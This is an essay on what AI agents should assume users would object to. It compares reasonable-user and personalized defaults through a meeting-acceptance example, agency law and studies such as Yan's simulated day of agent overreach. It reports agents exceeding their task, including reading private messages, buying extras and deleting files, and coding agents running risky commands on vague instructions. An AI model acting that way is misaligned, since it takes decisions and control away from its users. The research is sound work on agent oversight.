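# What AI agents should assume a user would object to: common defaults and individual differences

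## Acting on wishes the user never stated

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a person by operating other software. It can read mail, book travel, edit files and move meetings. People describe a task in a sentence or two, and the agent has to fill in the rest. Some gaps are factual, such as which train arrives before noon. Others concern what the user would want done in their name, and the user may have told the agent nothing about that. The agent can then go by what people in general would accept, or by what it can learn about this user.

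Users can react differently when an agent accepts a meeting without asking them. A colleague writes to a user, "Can you do Thursday at three?" The agent managing the user's inbox and calendar sees that the slot is free and accepts. A recruiter, whose work depends on filling his free time with conversations, is glad to see the meeting in his calendar. A lawyer resents the message sent in her name, because she had kept the afternoon open to think about a case or would have liked to answer the colleague herself.

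The agent made the same prediction for both users and was right both times. The message went out, the colleague took it as a yes, and the meeting entered the calendar without a clash. The agent was wrong only about how much the lawyer would welcome this. She may have wanted the afternoon free, in which case she objects to the result, or she may have wanted to reply herself, in which case she would object even if she would have said yes.

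### A true forecast and a wrong guess about its welcome

Small changes to the story would make it a different kind of failure. Suppose the lawyer keeps her court dates in a second calendar that the agent can't see, and a hearing clashes with the Thursday meeting. Then the agent wrongly predicted that the meeting could take place, and the recruiter would object just as much to the same mistake. If the lawyer had told the agent that morning never to answer colleagues for her, the agent ignored an instruction, which is a fault whatever her unstated wishes were. If the acceptance names a client and explains that the lawyer has time because that client dropped a lawsuit, it harms the client, and the lawyer's approval would not undo that harm.

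*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons why an agent's action may not match what its user intends or expects: untrustworthy components influence the language model, the model makes a mistake of its own, or the user disagrees with the course of action. The Thursday acceptance is an example of the third. In a smaller example from the paper, an agent that books a flight could take the departure city from the phone's location sensor, but some users would rather type it in, even if the sensor is accurate.

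OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, sorts the risks differently, into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The Thursday case would probably count as a misaligned goal. So does an assistant deleting every file when asked to "clean up my desktop". This category therefore includes actions that would anger nearly every user, like the deletion, as well as actions that anger the lawyer but please the recruiter, like the acceptance.

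A user may object to an action even if it falls within the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Yan distinguished whether the task called for an action from whether the participant wanted the agent to take it without asking. For example, the task called for a $35 ride to the airport, but a participant could still want the agent to ask before paying. Similarly, a lawyer who asks for help with her inbox has authorized a lot of work on it, but has not said whether she or the agent should answer her colleagues.

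The lawyer's annoyance is itself an outcome, so the agent's failure to foresee it can also be called a misprediction. It still differs from failing to foresee the hearing, because different evidence corrects each error. Access to the second calendar would have revealed the hearing, but to predict how the lawyer feels about a free afternoon, the agent needs to know something about her, or at least about people like her. An agent could therefore become very good at forecasting events without getting any better at predicting how a user will feel about them.

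### Why instructions run out

Wu and colleagues describe the usual parts of an agent: a language model, a standing prompt that sets out its job, a memory of past interactions and data, and a set of tools through which it acts. When a user asks it to book a flight, the agent picks a reservation tool, works out which personal details the tool needs, fetches them and makes the booking. At each step, the agent makes choices that the user did not specify.

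*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context together do not determine a single intended sequence of actions. A loosely worded request such as "accept it" is not underspecified when there is only one invitation on the screen. If several readings remain possible, an agent that picks one is making an assumption about the user. It could instead ask for clarification or defer the action.

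People leave things out because they expect the listener to supply them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios built around such omissions. For example, a user who says "Delete old documents to free up space" does not mean current projects or files that have no backup. The best model met every requirement in only 48.3% of the scenarios. Agents probably miss such things less often in ordinary use, because the study kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, and newer models have since come out. The study's screening matters more here than the score. Two independent reviewers checked that each scenario relied on expectations users share rather than the quirks of whoever wrote it, so the lawyer's wish to answer in person would probably not have passed.

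Sometimes the user has not yet formed a wish for the agent to discover. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for how agents and users work together, allows for preferences that users withhold, have only half formed, or do not know they have until the interaction brings them out. Yan's data contain something similar. Before the simulated day, participants said which kinds of action the agent should never take. When 56 later requests for such actions came back to them for a decision, they approved 24. Yan cannot tell why they changed their minds. The lawyer, too, may not have known how much she wanted the afternoon until she saw that it was gone.

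Users can state some of their wishes in advance. Microsoft lets people tell Copilot, its assistant, to answer meeting invitations in Outlook according to who sent them, the words in the title and the user's working hours. *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot* suggests the instruction "Always accept meetings from my manager if my calendar is free", which Copilot displays for the user to approve before it takes effect. This is very close to the Thursday example, except that the user has stated the wish. But a rule about managers doesn't cover a message from a colleague, and people seem reluctant to write rules that settle much in advance. Yan had 35 of the participants set one standing rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow the action, forbid it, or have the agent ask each time. For 114 of the 140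 rules, they chose to have the agent ask.

### Act, ask, prepare or hold back

The agent has four choices when it finds the colleague's message in the inbox. It can act by sending the acceptance, ask the user whether to accept, prepare the action without completing it (for instance, by saving a reply as a draft), or hold back and leave the message alone.

An agent that acts on an incomplete request may know it is making an assumption, or it may not have noticed that anything was missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which examines agents that research a question and write long answers, sorts their responses to such requests into asking, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of having noticed the gap. A stated assumption is useful in a written answer because the reader can correct it and ask again. It helps the lawyer less if the agent tells her only afterwards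 that it assumed she was available during her free slot, because the colleague already has the reply.

Preparing is easy to overlook as a separate choice, partly because requests rarely say how far the agent should go. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test of agents on incomplete tasks, recommends that users state which result they expect, because a diagnosis, a proposed change and an applied change are different outcomes. It also finds that agents rarely ask for clarification when the user has not stated the limits on what they may do. A draft acceptance, which is a proposed change, gives the recruiter most of what he wanted and leaves the lawyer no worse off, provided that both look at their drafts before Thursday.

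Yan warns that asking the user "is not a neutral compromise". Asking leaves the decision to the user at a particular moment, and their answer depends partly on that moment. For actions the user can reverse, Yan also proposes an option between acting and preparing, in which the agent starts a short countdown, acts unless the user cancels, and lets the user undo the action afterwards. For an email, the countdown helps more than the undo, because undoing doesn't help once the recipient has read the message.

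Agents faced these choices before language models existed. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a system that researchers at the University of Southern California used for over six months in the Palm handheld era. Each researcher had a personal agent that could reschedule a meeting when its user was running late, order lunch, or respond to an invitation to give a talk. The agents bid against one another to find a speaker, and each bid stated separately whether the user was able to give the talk and whether the user was willing. In one auction, an agent bid that its user was able but unwilling. Likewise, a free slot on Thursday is evidence that the lawyer is able, but it doesn't show whether the lawyer is willing.

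Scerri and colleagues faced the same problem as the designers of current agents. The agent often needed information from the user to decide well, but could not keep interrupting the user to get it. Earlier systems committed to either deciding alone or handing over the decision and waiting. Electric Elves could also delay the decision by telling the others that the joint activity would start late. In the Thursday example, the agent could similarly tell the colleague that an answer will follow by the evening. This would keep the slot open while the agent waits for the lawyer, but it too would be a message in her name that she did not ask for.

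### Defaults and their two errors

A *default* is what the agent does when neither the user nor the situation has settled the matter. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses the word in nearly the same way, to mean the assistant's "best guess" when the user or developer hasn't specified a preference. An *override* is an instruction from the user, or evidence about the user, that replaces the default, such as the approved rule about the manager's invitations.

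Doing nothing is a default as well. If the agent doesn't answer the message, the colleague waits, perhaps takes the silence for a no, and gives the slot to someone else. A designer who builds a mail agent that never replies has made a choice that affects the recruiter's Thursday, even if the recruiter can't point to anything the agent did. Some published rules explicitly make inaction the default, as OpenAI's do for conflicts between two of their highest-ranking principles.

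Some agents in use act by default, whether or not anyone chose that default. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents incomplete instructions for maintaining software systems and measured how often they went ahead. The agents acted in 72.3% of runs when the instructions revealed most about the user's intent, and in 58.5% when they revealed least. Even the most cautious system acted in 36.4% of runs at the vaguest level. One system acted more readily than the others, which raises the pooled figures. Still, the agents acted about as often when a command could do wide or irreversible damage (64.0%) as when it could not (65.5%).

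An *unstated preference* is a wish about an outcome that the user has not told the agent. An *objection* is a user's judgement that the agent should not have brought about an outcome, even if it carried out the action correctly. The user need not voice an objection; the lawyer, for example, may just withdraw the agent's access to her mail. A *misfire* is either of the two ways a default can go wrong.

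| | This user would be glad of the action | This user would object |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | The recruiter finds the meeting in his calendar | *Unwanted action*: the lawyer finds her afternoon gone |
| The agent holds back | *Missed action*: the recruiter loses the slot | The lawyer answers the colleague herself |

An agent that always accepts does what the recruiter wants but not what the lawyer wants, and one that never accepts does the reverse. Asking and preparing are intermediate options. Both take some of the user's attention, and either can still lead to a missed action if the user doesn't respond in time. A designer choosing among the four options therefore has to weigh the harm from each kind of error against the burden of asking.

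### The two positions

One position is that the agent should follow the *reasonable-user standard* and do what a reasonable user in this situation would accept. OpenAI's rules take a similar approach, under which the assistant should assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being". The agent would then treat the recruiter and the lawyer the same way until one of them says otherwise, and both can know in advance how it will act. This standard differs from a *majority default*, under which the agent does whatever most users would choose for that kind of action. For example, most people might be happy to let an agent accept meetings, while a reasonable person would still see why it should check first.

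The other position favours *personalization*, fitting the agent's default to what is known or predicted about one user. If the lawyer has answered her last thirty invitations herself, the agent should leave this one to her, whatever other people would like. Wu and colleagues argue for this approach for personal data, proposing an assistant that observes which permissions a user grants and refuses, then makes later decisions on that user's behalf.

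Both sides accept that a clear instruction from the user overrides the default. They disagree about what an agent should assume before the user gives one, and part of that disagreement is about what "situation" means. If the situation is only a free slot and a polite request, the reasonable-user standard gives the same answer for the recruiter and the lawyer. But if it also includes the fact that this user is a lawyer who guards her afternoons, the standard already covers much of what personalization would add.

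## What the reasonable-user standard asks of an agent

How much the reasonable-user standard differs from personalization depends on what "reasonable" means, and people use the word in at least four ways. It can refer to what most users want, what a user could justify wanting, what a typical user in this role and situation wants, or how a reasonable assistant would read this user's words. An agent that has just opened the colleague's message about Thursday would act differently depending on which meaning its designers intended.

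### Four meanings of "reasonable"

Suppose the recruiter and the lawyer have each told their agent "Look after my inbox this week", and a survey finds that seven in ten users are glad to have an agent fill their free slots. Both the instruction and the survey are invented so that we can change the meaning of "reasonable" while keeping everything else fixed.

On the *majority reading*, the agent follows the survey and accepts for both users, and the lawyer is among the three in ten who lose out. If "reasonable" meant only this, the standard would be the same as a majority default. The answer would also depend on the survey's wording, since some people might change their minds if the question mentioned that the reply goes out in their name.

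Under the *justification reading*, an objection counts because of the reasons for it, not the number of people who share it. The lawyer can explain her objection in terms the recruiter would understand, because it is ordinary to want an afternoon to think about a case. He can explain just as well why he wants the meeting. Since both wishes are justifiable, this reading doesn't settle which should prevail, but it does give the agent a reason for caution. A sensible user could object to the agent accepting the meeting, and a draft would avoid that objection with little inconvenience, so the agent drafts a reply or asks. This reading does rule out objections that nobody could defend, such as a user's complaint that the agent opened the messages it was supposed to manage. However, people can justify a great many objections, and an agent that deferred to all of them would rarely act.

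On the *role reading*, the agent accepts for the recruiter, because a typical recruiter wants conversations in his calendar. For a typical lawyer with a case coming up, it asks or leaves the message alone. Both users get what they want, but only because they are typical. A lawyer who is spending the week at an advice clinic may want every slot filled, and the agent then misjudges her unless its description of her "role and situation" includes the clinic. The more detailed that description is, the closer this reading comes to personalization.

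Legal scholars call this the individualization problem. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) says the problem is whether reasonableness should take account of differences such as age, ability, culture and gender, and he thinks it is difficult for every theory. Ignoring these differences can look absurd. Tobia quotes the American judge Stephen Breyer, who wrote that a court need not pretend a seventeen-year-old was the statistical average, "a working, married, 35-year-old white female with a high school degree".

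The *assistant's reading* starts from what the user said. A secretary in her first week would probably take "Look after my inbox" to cover routine acknowledgements but not promises of her employer's time, so she would draft a reply to the colleague and wait. If the recruiter had said "Get my week filled", she would accept. If the lawyer had said "Sort my inbox", she would only label the message. Only the user's words change between these cases, not the users, their jobs or the survey.

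| Reading | What the agent goes by | For the recruiter | For the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | What most users want | Accept | Accept |
| Justification | Which objections a user could defend | Draft or ask | Draft or ask |
| Role | What a typical user in this job and situation wants | Accept | Ask or leave it |
| Assistant's | What this user's words mean in context | Draft; accept if he said "Get my week filled" | Draft; only label it if she said "Sort my inbox" |

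OpenAI's phrase "an average, reasonable human being" seems to combine the majority and justification readings, which conflict in this example. The assistant's reading is probably the best starting point for an agent, because it can draw on the others. A good secretary knows what most people like, which objections make sense and what a lawyer's week looks like, and she uses all of this to work out what her employer meant.

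### Known meaning first, reasonable meaning second

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law on people who act for others, includes a rule for interpreting instructions (section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, 2025). Under this rule, an agent interprets an instruction by any meaning that the agent knows the principal (the person the agent acts for) gives to it. If the agent knows of no such meaning, the agent interprets the instruction as "a reasonable person in the agent's position" would, given the context, the circumstances the agent has noticed and the agent's duty of loyalty. A computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, according to the textbook author Kleinberger (2011), so section 2.02 is useful here only as a rule of interpretation.

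Suppose the lawyer tells her agent "Say yes to the usual ones", and the agent knows from an earlier exchange that she means only the Monday team meeting. The agent should not accept the Thursday meeting, even if nearly everyone else would use the phrase for any routine meeting with a colleague. A temporary secretary who has never worked for her doesn't know what she means by the phrase, so his reading would be reasonable if he accepted the Thursday meeting, even though she would object.

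Under this rule, the two positions in the debate, personalization and the reasonable-user standard, apply in sequence. If the agent knows what this user means, it should act on that, and otherwise it should fall back on what a reasonable user would mean. Supporters of the standard have no reason to ignore a meaning the agent knows, and personalization still requires a default for new users.

They can still disagree about evidence that falls short of knowledge. Suppose the lawyer has answered her last thirty invitations herself but has never said why. The agent doesn't know that she wants to answer the next one too. But section 2.02 counts circumstances that the agent has noticed, and a reasonable secretary who had noticed this pattern would leave the thirty-first for her to answer. Evidence about the individual therefore matters in the second step as well. A statistical guess that she would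 object because similar users have objected is harder to deal with. She has given the agent no sign of it, and a human secretary would rarely have such a guess. Supporters of personalization would treat it as part of the context, while supporters of a common standard would probably want it to be very reliable before the agent used it.

The phrase "in the agent's position" may also set a higher standard for software than for a secretary. A program with access to five years of mail could have notice of everything in it, and a reasonable agent might then have to weigh all of that before answering the colleague. An agent that has opened only today's messages has much less to consider.

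Section 2.02 also lets an agent take steps that the principal never mentioned, if they are "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. In Open Casebook's examples, a driver who takes a package across the country may buy fuel on the way, and an auctioneer who sells a man's painted figurines may accept bids. However, an agent who buys gaming books for that man may not sign a contract that gives up his right to a trial over bullying at school. If an AI agent's job is to fill the week, accepting the Thursday meeting is like accepting a bid. If its job is to sort the mail, accepting the meeting is more like signing that contract, because the agent came across the meeting while sorting but did not need to accept it to finish the job.

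Even explicit permission can lapse. Section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) ends an agent's authority when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose the lawyer said in spring that her agent could accept invitations from colleagues, and her calendar in October shows a trial starting on Friday. A reasonable assistant would ask her before accepting an invitation for Thursday.

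### Defaults that follow the majority and defaults that make people speak

A reasonable reading will not settle every case, so designers have to give the agent a default for the rest. Courts face the same problem when a contract doesn't cover a point in dispute. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), examined how courts should choose the missing term. One answer is a *majoritarian default*, the term that most parties would have agreed to. It saves effort because only the minority has to write a different term. In the invented survey, three users in ten would have to write an exception if the agent accepted meetings by default, compared with seven in ten if it did not.

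This count weights all errors equally. If an unwanted acceptance hurts the lawyer much more than a missed meeting hurts the recruiter, the default that fewer people need to change could still do more harm.

Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a default term that at least one party would not want, so that this party has a reason to say what it does want. They called this a *penalty default*. In American sales law, if a contract leaves out the price, a court can supply a reasonable one. If it leaves out the quantity, the court will generally not enforce it, which amounts to a default quantity of zero. This gives the parties a reason to state the quantity themselves, which is much easier for them than it would be for a court to work it out later.

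Their best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, which kept the mill idle for longer. The court decided that the carrier did not owe the lost profits because it had no reason to foresee them. A mill owner who would lose a lot from a delay therefore has a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

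An agent works the same way if it accepts no meetings until its user says which ones it may. The recruiter loses a slot or two, gets annoyed and writes a rule. But this only works if he notices the loss, and a user who never sees the colleague's message won't. The rule may also settle little, since most of the standing rules in Yan's study were only instructions to ask.

Ayres and Gertner were partly concerned with parties who deliberately withhold information because revealing it would weaken their bargaining position. The lawyer isn't bargaining with her mail program, and she has probably never thought about the question. The company that sells the agent may be a better target for a penalty default. If the agent can't send anything in a user's name until the user has chosen a setting, the company has a good reason to explain the choice clearly at sign-up, since its product does much less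 until the user chooses.

A penalty default goes against what most users want at the time, so it can fail the majority reading of the standard. It can still pass the justification reading, because a reasonable user might accept it for the first week so that the agent learns early what it may do.

### What people count as reasonable

Legal theorists have long disagreed about whether reasonable conduct is what people commonly do or what they ought to do. Tobia calls these the statistical and prescriptive theories, and they correspond roughly to the majority and justification readings. To learn which theory ordinary people follow, he had people judge quantities from a range of legal settings, such as how long a criminal trial is delayed, and compared the amounts they thought average, ideal and reasonable. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026), which reused his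 questions, reports that his survey covered thirteen scenarios and more than two hundred participants.

The reasonable amount usually fell between the average and the ideal. Participants put the average delay before a criminal trial at seventeen weeks, the ideal at seven and the reasonable delay at ten. For returning a product when the warranty gives no period, they put the average at four weeks, the ideal at six and the reasonable time at five. The same pattern appeared for loan interest, the time to accept a contract offer and the number of loud events at a football field near people's homes. Average and ideal together predicted the reasonable amount better than either did alone, and Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid of the two. He does not claim it lies exactly halfway, and the ten weeks for a trial are closer to the ideal.

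Some of an agent's choices are quantities too, such as how much to spend before asking. Suppose people believe that human assistants spend up to $60 without asking, but think $20 would be ideal. If Tobia's result carries over, they would call some amount in between reasonable, and both a survey of habits and a panel of ethicists would miss it. Accepting a meeting is harder to put on a scale, although drafting a reply falls between sending it and leaving the message alone. Tobia also points out that people can be wrong about what is common, so a designer who measures what assistants actually do could choose a default that users find strange.

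In four experiments, Jaeger (2021) found that participants' judgements of careless behaviour consistently depended on what other people do, and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes from the research since then that ordinary people use neither a cost-benefit test nor a demanding moral one. A company could therefore carefully calculate which default does the most good on balance and still find that users consider it unreasonable.

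Relying on common practice is awkward when a technology is new, because few people have settled expectations about what a mail agent normally does. Once several companies ship agents that accept meetings automatically, people may come to judge this reasonable because it is common. The standard would then partly reflect decisions the companies had already made.

### Whether a language model can judge what is reasonable

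An agent can't survey the public before it answers each message, so its language model has to estimate what people would find reasonable. An early proposal, *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), suggested that models may already have what they need for a human-like understanding of reasonableness, but that nobody would know without testing for it specifically.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three earlier studies of human judgement with language models in place of the participants. A model may have memorised what legal textbooks say, and it may give the answer the questioner seems to want. To limit both problems, Arbel put each case to the model in a fresh session with no memory of the others, and compared the answers across versions of a case. In some sessions, Arbel assigned the model an invented persona with an age, a political leaning and a short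 character sketch. The repeated studies produced nearly 10,000 judgements, and Arbel looked mainly at whether the models' answers changed in the same direction as people's.

The first study used accident stories from Jaeger's work. People rated someone who skipped a precaution about 5 points more negligent, on a 21-point scale, when 90% of others took it than when 10% did. The precaution's cost changed their ratings by only about 1 point, which could have been chance. The models' ratings also depended more on common practice than on cost, but both effects were larger than in people, at 9.7 and 4.4 points.

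The second study is closer to an agent's problem because it concerns consent. A customer buys a product mainly to earn reward points and doesn't care about the product itself. In one version, the shop assistant lies about what the product is, and in the other, about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought the customer had consented more in that version. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern, but the models rated consent much lower overall. For the lie about the points, people's ratings averaged 4.7 on a 7-point scale and the models' averaged 2.4. An agent that relied on such a model might ask for permission more often than people think necessary.

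In the third study, a company had promised a consumer that there were no fees, but the small print allowed a $2.99 charge on every payment. Like people, all eight models rated a court as likely to enforce the fee, gave a lower rating to whether the consumer had consented to it, and gave the lowest rating to whether it was fair. Five models' answers were closer to those of ordinary people than to those of legally trained respondents, though with eight models this could easily be chance.

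Arbel concludes that the models are better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. An agent has to do both. For example, it has to know that people dislike it when someone commits their time without asking, and judge whether they dislike it enough to make a draft worth the delay.

Patel and colleagues compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions, including Tobia's thirteen. About half of the people gave reasonable amounts and the rest gave ideal ones. The models' typical answers were often close to the human ones, but the models' answers varied less. Nearly all the models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. For the reasonable time to detain an immigrant before deportation, the median was 10 days among people and 90 among models, so Patel and colleagues seem generous in saying that no typical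 model answer was wildly different from the human one.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better calibrated. The larger problem is that participants judged accidents, contracts and official conduct, not whether they would accept a reply that software had sent in their name. The results make it plausible that a model can recognise the considerations people would raise about the Thursday meeting, but we don't know how accurately it would weigh them.

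Models may also favour the majority reading. Arbel writes that they have a "majoritarian bent" because they learn the most common patterns in text and are then trained further on general human preferences. He adds that general models have difficulty simulating specific individuals. An agent that relies on its model's idea of "a reasonable user" may therefore assume that the user is happy to have free slots filled, and overlook that the lawyer's objection is reasonable too.

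### The argument for the standard

The case for the reasonable-user standard has four premises:

1. An agent can apply the standard without collecting personal data.
2. Users, and the people who write to them, can predict what the agent will do.
3. The agent treats users alike.
4. Outsiders can check whether the agent kept to the standard.

If these premises are true, they support the conclusion that an agent should do what a reasonable user would accept whenever the actual user has not settled the matter. Each premise is partly true, to an extent that depends on which meaning of "reasonable" the agent uses.

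The claim about personal data holds for the majority and justification readings. An agent that uses the role reading has to know that its user is a lawyer, and one that uses the assistant's reading needs the context of her instruction. A mail agent can already see much of this as it works. It still doesn't have to keep a record of her habits or compare her with other users, which is an advantage for privacy, especially for people who don't want a company to hold a profile of them.

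Predictability is a weaker argument for the reasonable-user standard than it seems. Patel and colleagues illustrate the legal distinction between rules and standards with a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit, which is a rule, and reasonable care, which is a standard. Anyone can predict what an agent will do if it follows the rule "Never send a reply without approval", but "Do what a reasonable user would accept" calls for judgement in each case, and two careful people can judge differently. A personalized agent can also be predictable, at least to its user, who may know after a few months exactly what it leaves to her. A colleague who writes to her doesn't know this, so the argument from predictability is most convincing for strangers and new users.

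Treating users alike is fair only if the common treatment suits them about equally well. When the agent accepts by default, the recruiter gets what he wants without doing anything. The lawyer has to discover the default, find the setting and write an exception, then do it again with the next product. People whose habits match the default may not notice that there is one.

Critics have long complained that the reasonable-person standard treats one group's habits as everyone's. Arbel cites feminist scholars who have argued that the reasonable person was in practice often a reasonable man. He also quotes the legal scholar Mayo Moran, who wrote that this person tends to "bear a rather suspicious similarity to the judge". An agent's idea of a reasonable user might similarly resemble its designers. Someone at a software company where colleagues book time in each other's calendars all day could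 easily assume that any reasonable user wants free slots filled. *How Do People Come to Judge What Is “Reasonable”?*, a review of research from several fields, proposes that people's social circumstances shape what they judge reasonable, which would explain how designers could treat their own habits as universal without intending to.

Patel and colleagues' figures support the complaint only weakly. When they compared respondents by age, gender, ethnicity and education, they found significant differences on just three of the 25 questions. The models' answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents, but the differences were small. This doesn't refute the complaint, because nearly three quarters of the respondents were white and most of the questions concerned simple amounts. A default about who may speak for whom could divide people more. The lawyer's difficulty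 also doesn't depend on her belonging to a disadvantaged group. She is in a minority on this one question, as most people are on some question.

The last premise is probably the strongest. An auditor can show a panel the colleague's message, the user's instruction and the agent's reply, and ask whether a reasonable user would accept what the agent did. With a fully personalized agent, often only the user can judge whether it acted well, and she may have changed her mind since it acted.

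A panel can be unfair to the agent, though. *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* reports three studies suggesting that ordinary people's judgements of what was reasonable depend on how things turned out. If the Thursday meeting led to a large contract, the panel may approve of the agent's decision to accept it. If the lawyer lost her case that week, the panel may not approve, even though the agent had the same information both times. Section 2.02 avoids this problem because its test is what the agent reasonably understood when it decided how to act. An auditor can avoid it by not telling the panel what happened afterwards.

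The auditor must also find out what the agent knew about this user, because section 2.02 doesn't excuse an agent for choosing a reading that would suit most people if it knew she meant something else. For the Thursday reply, the auditor needs a log of which of the lawyer's messages and past decisions were in the agent's context when it accepted.

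## How far users disagree about the same action

The reasonable-user standard fails for the lawyer because she is in a minority about the Thursday meeting, so how often it fails depends on how large such minorities usually are. If 2% of users object to an action, a designer can have the agent act by default and let those users write an exception, but if 40% object, either default will be wrong for many people. The most direct figures come from the simulated day in Yan's study of August 2026.

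### Eighteen actions in one day

The 113 participants were US residents who worked outside the software industry. Yan recruited them through the research service UserTesting and registered the main analyses in advance. Participants read that their job was "like supervising a new assistant", then followed the agent through a morning of email and calendar work, an afternoon trip to the airport and an evening of tidying up. The agent sent no real messages and made no real payments.

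Eleven of the 18 actions served the day's stated goals, such as replying to a dinner host or booking the ride to the airport. In the other seven, the agent proposed going beyond those goals, for example by calling the airport to confirm the flight, buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Yan calls these seven overreach, although a considerate human assistant might well do one or two of them.

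Participants used one of three permission designs. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, 44 people decided on the ten actions that a language model referred to them, including all seven that went beyond the task. The other eight actions ran automatically. In the third, 35 people wrote four standing rules, and the agent asked them only when a rule told it to.

People who wrote their own rules were less protected. They and their rules stopped 39.6% of the actions beyond the task, compared with 59.6% among people who decided every step and 53.9% among people helped by a model. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers' rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the step-by-step group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap to the model-assisted group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple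 comparisons. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but they did not reliably save time when the time spent writing them was included.

The step-by-step group is the most useful for measuring disagreement because the same 34 people answered about every action. The table shows their decisions on the seven actions that went beyond the task, the majority default for each, and how many people that default would go against.

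| Proposed action | Approved | Majority default | Decisions against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88.2%) | Act | 4 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | Hold back | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | Hold back | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | Hold back | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | Hold back | 12 |
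| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | Hold back | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (20.6%) | Hold back | 7 |
| All seven | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | | 70 (29.4%) |

An agent that used the majority's choice as its default for each action would call the airport, which four people refused. It would take none of the other six actions, although participants approved them 66 times. In total it would go against 70 of the 238 decisions, or 29.4%. An agent that never did anything beyond the task would go against 96. The difference of 26 comes entirely from the airport call, the only one of the seven actions that most people wanted.

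If a share *p* of users approves an action, the majority default is wrong for the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Its error rate therefore never exceeds half, and it reaches half when users split evenly, as they did in the model-assisted group, where 22 of 44 people approved the travel insurance. Across that group's 308 decisions, majority defaults would be wrong 112 times, or 36.4%.

These rates apply to actions the user hadn't asked for. In the step-by-step group, people refused only 5.9% of the actions that the task required, so a default would be wrong much less often. The Thursday acceptance falls between these two kinds of action. A user who says "Look after my inbox" has asked for something like it, though less clearly than Yan's participants asked for the airport ride.

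### Approval and objection are different measurements

Yan's participants judged proposals, but an objection is to something the agent has already done, and a person may accept one and not the other. Someone may reject a proposed call to the airport as pointless, yet not mind learning that the agent made it. The lawyer may be the opposite case, someone who would approve the action if asked but object once it was done. If so, an approval rate would count her as a satisfied user.

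The 29.4% therefore measures how often people would have decided differently from the majority when asked. An agent that acted without asking could take unwanted actions more or less often than that. Yan also collected something closer to objections by having participants mark each action that had run, at the end of the day, as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure", but the paper doesn't report their answers. Even if it did, the step-by-step group would have few actions to object to, because they had already refused most of what they disliked. To measure unwanted actions properly, a study has to let the agent act first.

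The sample is also small, at 34 people. If twelve of them approve of an action, the share of the wider population who would approve could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to about half, so we can't be sure that most people would choose "hold back" for all six actions.

### Between actions, between people and within one person

Users' answers can vary because the actions differ, because the people differ, or because one person decides differently on different occasions. A designer can handle differences between actions by setting a default for each kind of action, without knowing anything about the user. Personalization could account for differences between people. Neither approach helps much when the same user would approve an action on one occasion and refuse it on another.

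In Yan's data, the choice of action accounts for only about 17% of the variance in the step-by-step group's 238 decisions, if we score each approval as 1 and each refusal as 0. Nearly all of that comes from the airport call. Among the other six actions, the figure is only about 1%, even though reading someone's private messages and buying $12 of insurance seem very different.

The rest of the variance combines differences between people with differences within one person. Each participant decided on each action only once, so these 238 decisions can't separate the two. Yan's totals also don't show whether the twelve people who bought insurance were the same twelve who let the agent read their messages. If they were, an agent could learn a lot about a user from one or two decisions, but if each action attracted a different twelve, it would have to learn about each kind of action separately.

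One person's answers can differ even within a category of action. Before the simulated day, participants considered eight short examples, two for each of the four categories, and said whether the agent should act automatically, ask first or never do it. Among the 35 participants who wrote rules, the two answers differed in 66 of the 140 pairs. Most of these differences reflect the examples rather than indecision. One spending example was a small fee needed to finish something the user had requested, and the other was an optional extra that nobody had mentioned. A person can sensibly allow the fee and forbid the extra, but the rule for spending money had to cover both. Across the four categories, people made the rule "ask" for 53 of the 66 pairs with differing answers.

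Broad categories therefore partly explain why 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", but they don't explain the rules about private data. The user hadn't requested either of the examples in that category or either of the private-data actions during the day, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing the task needed. Even so, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", ten chose "never" and two chose to allow such actions. When the agent then asked those 23 people whether it could read their private messages, 17 agreed.

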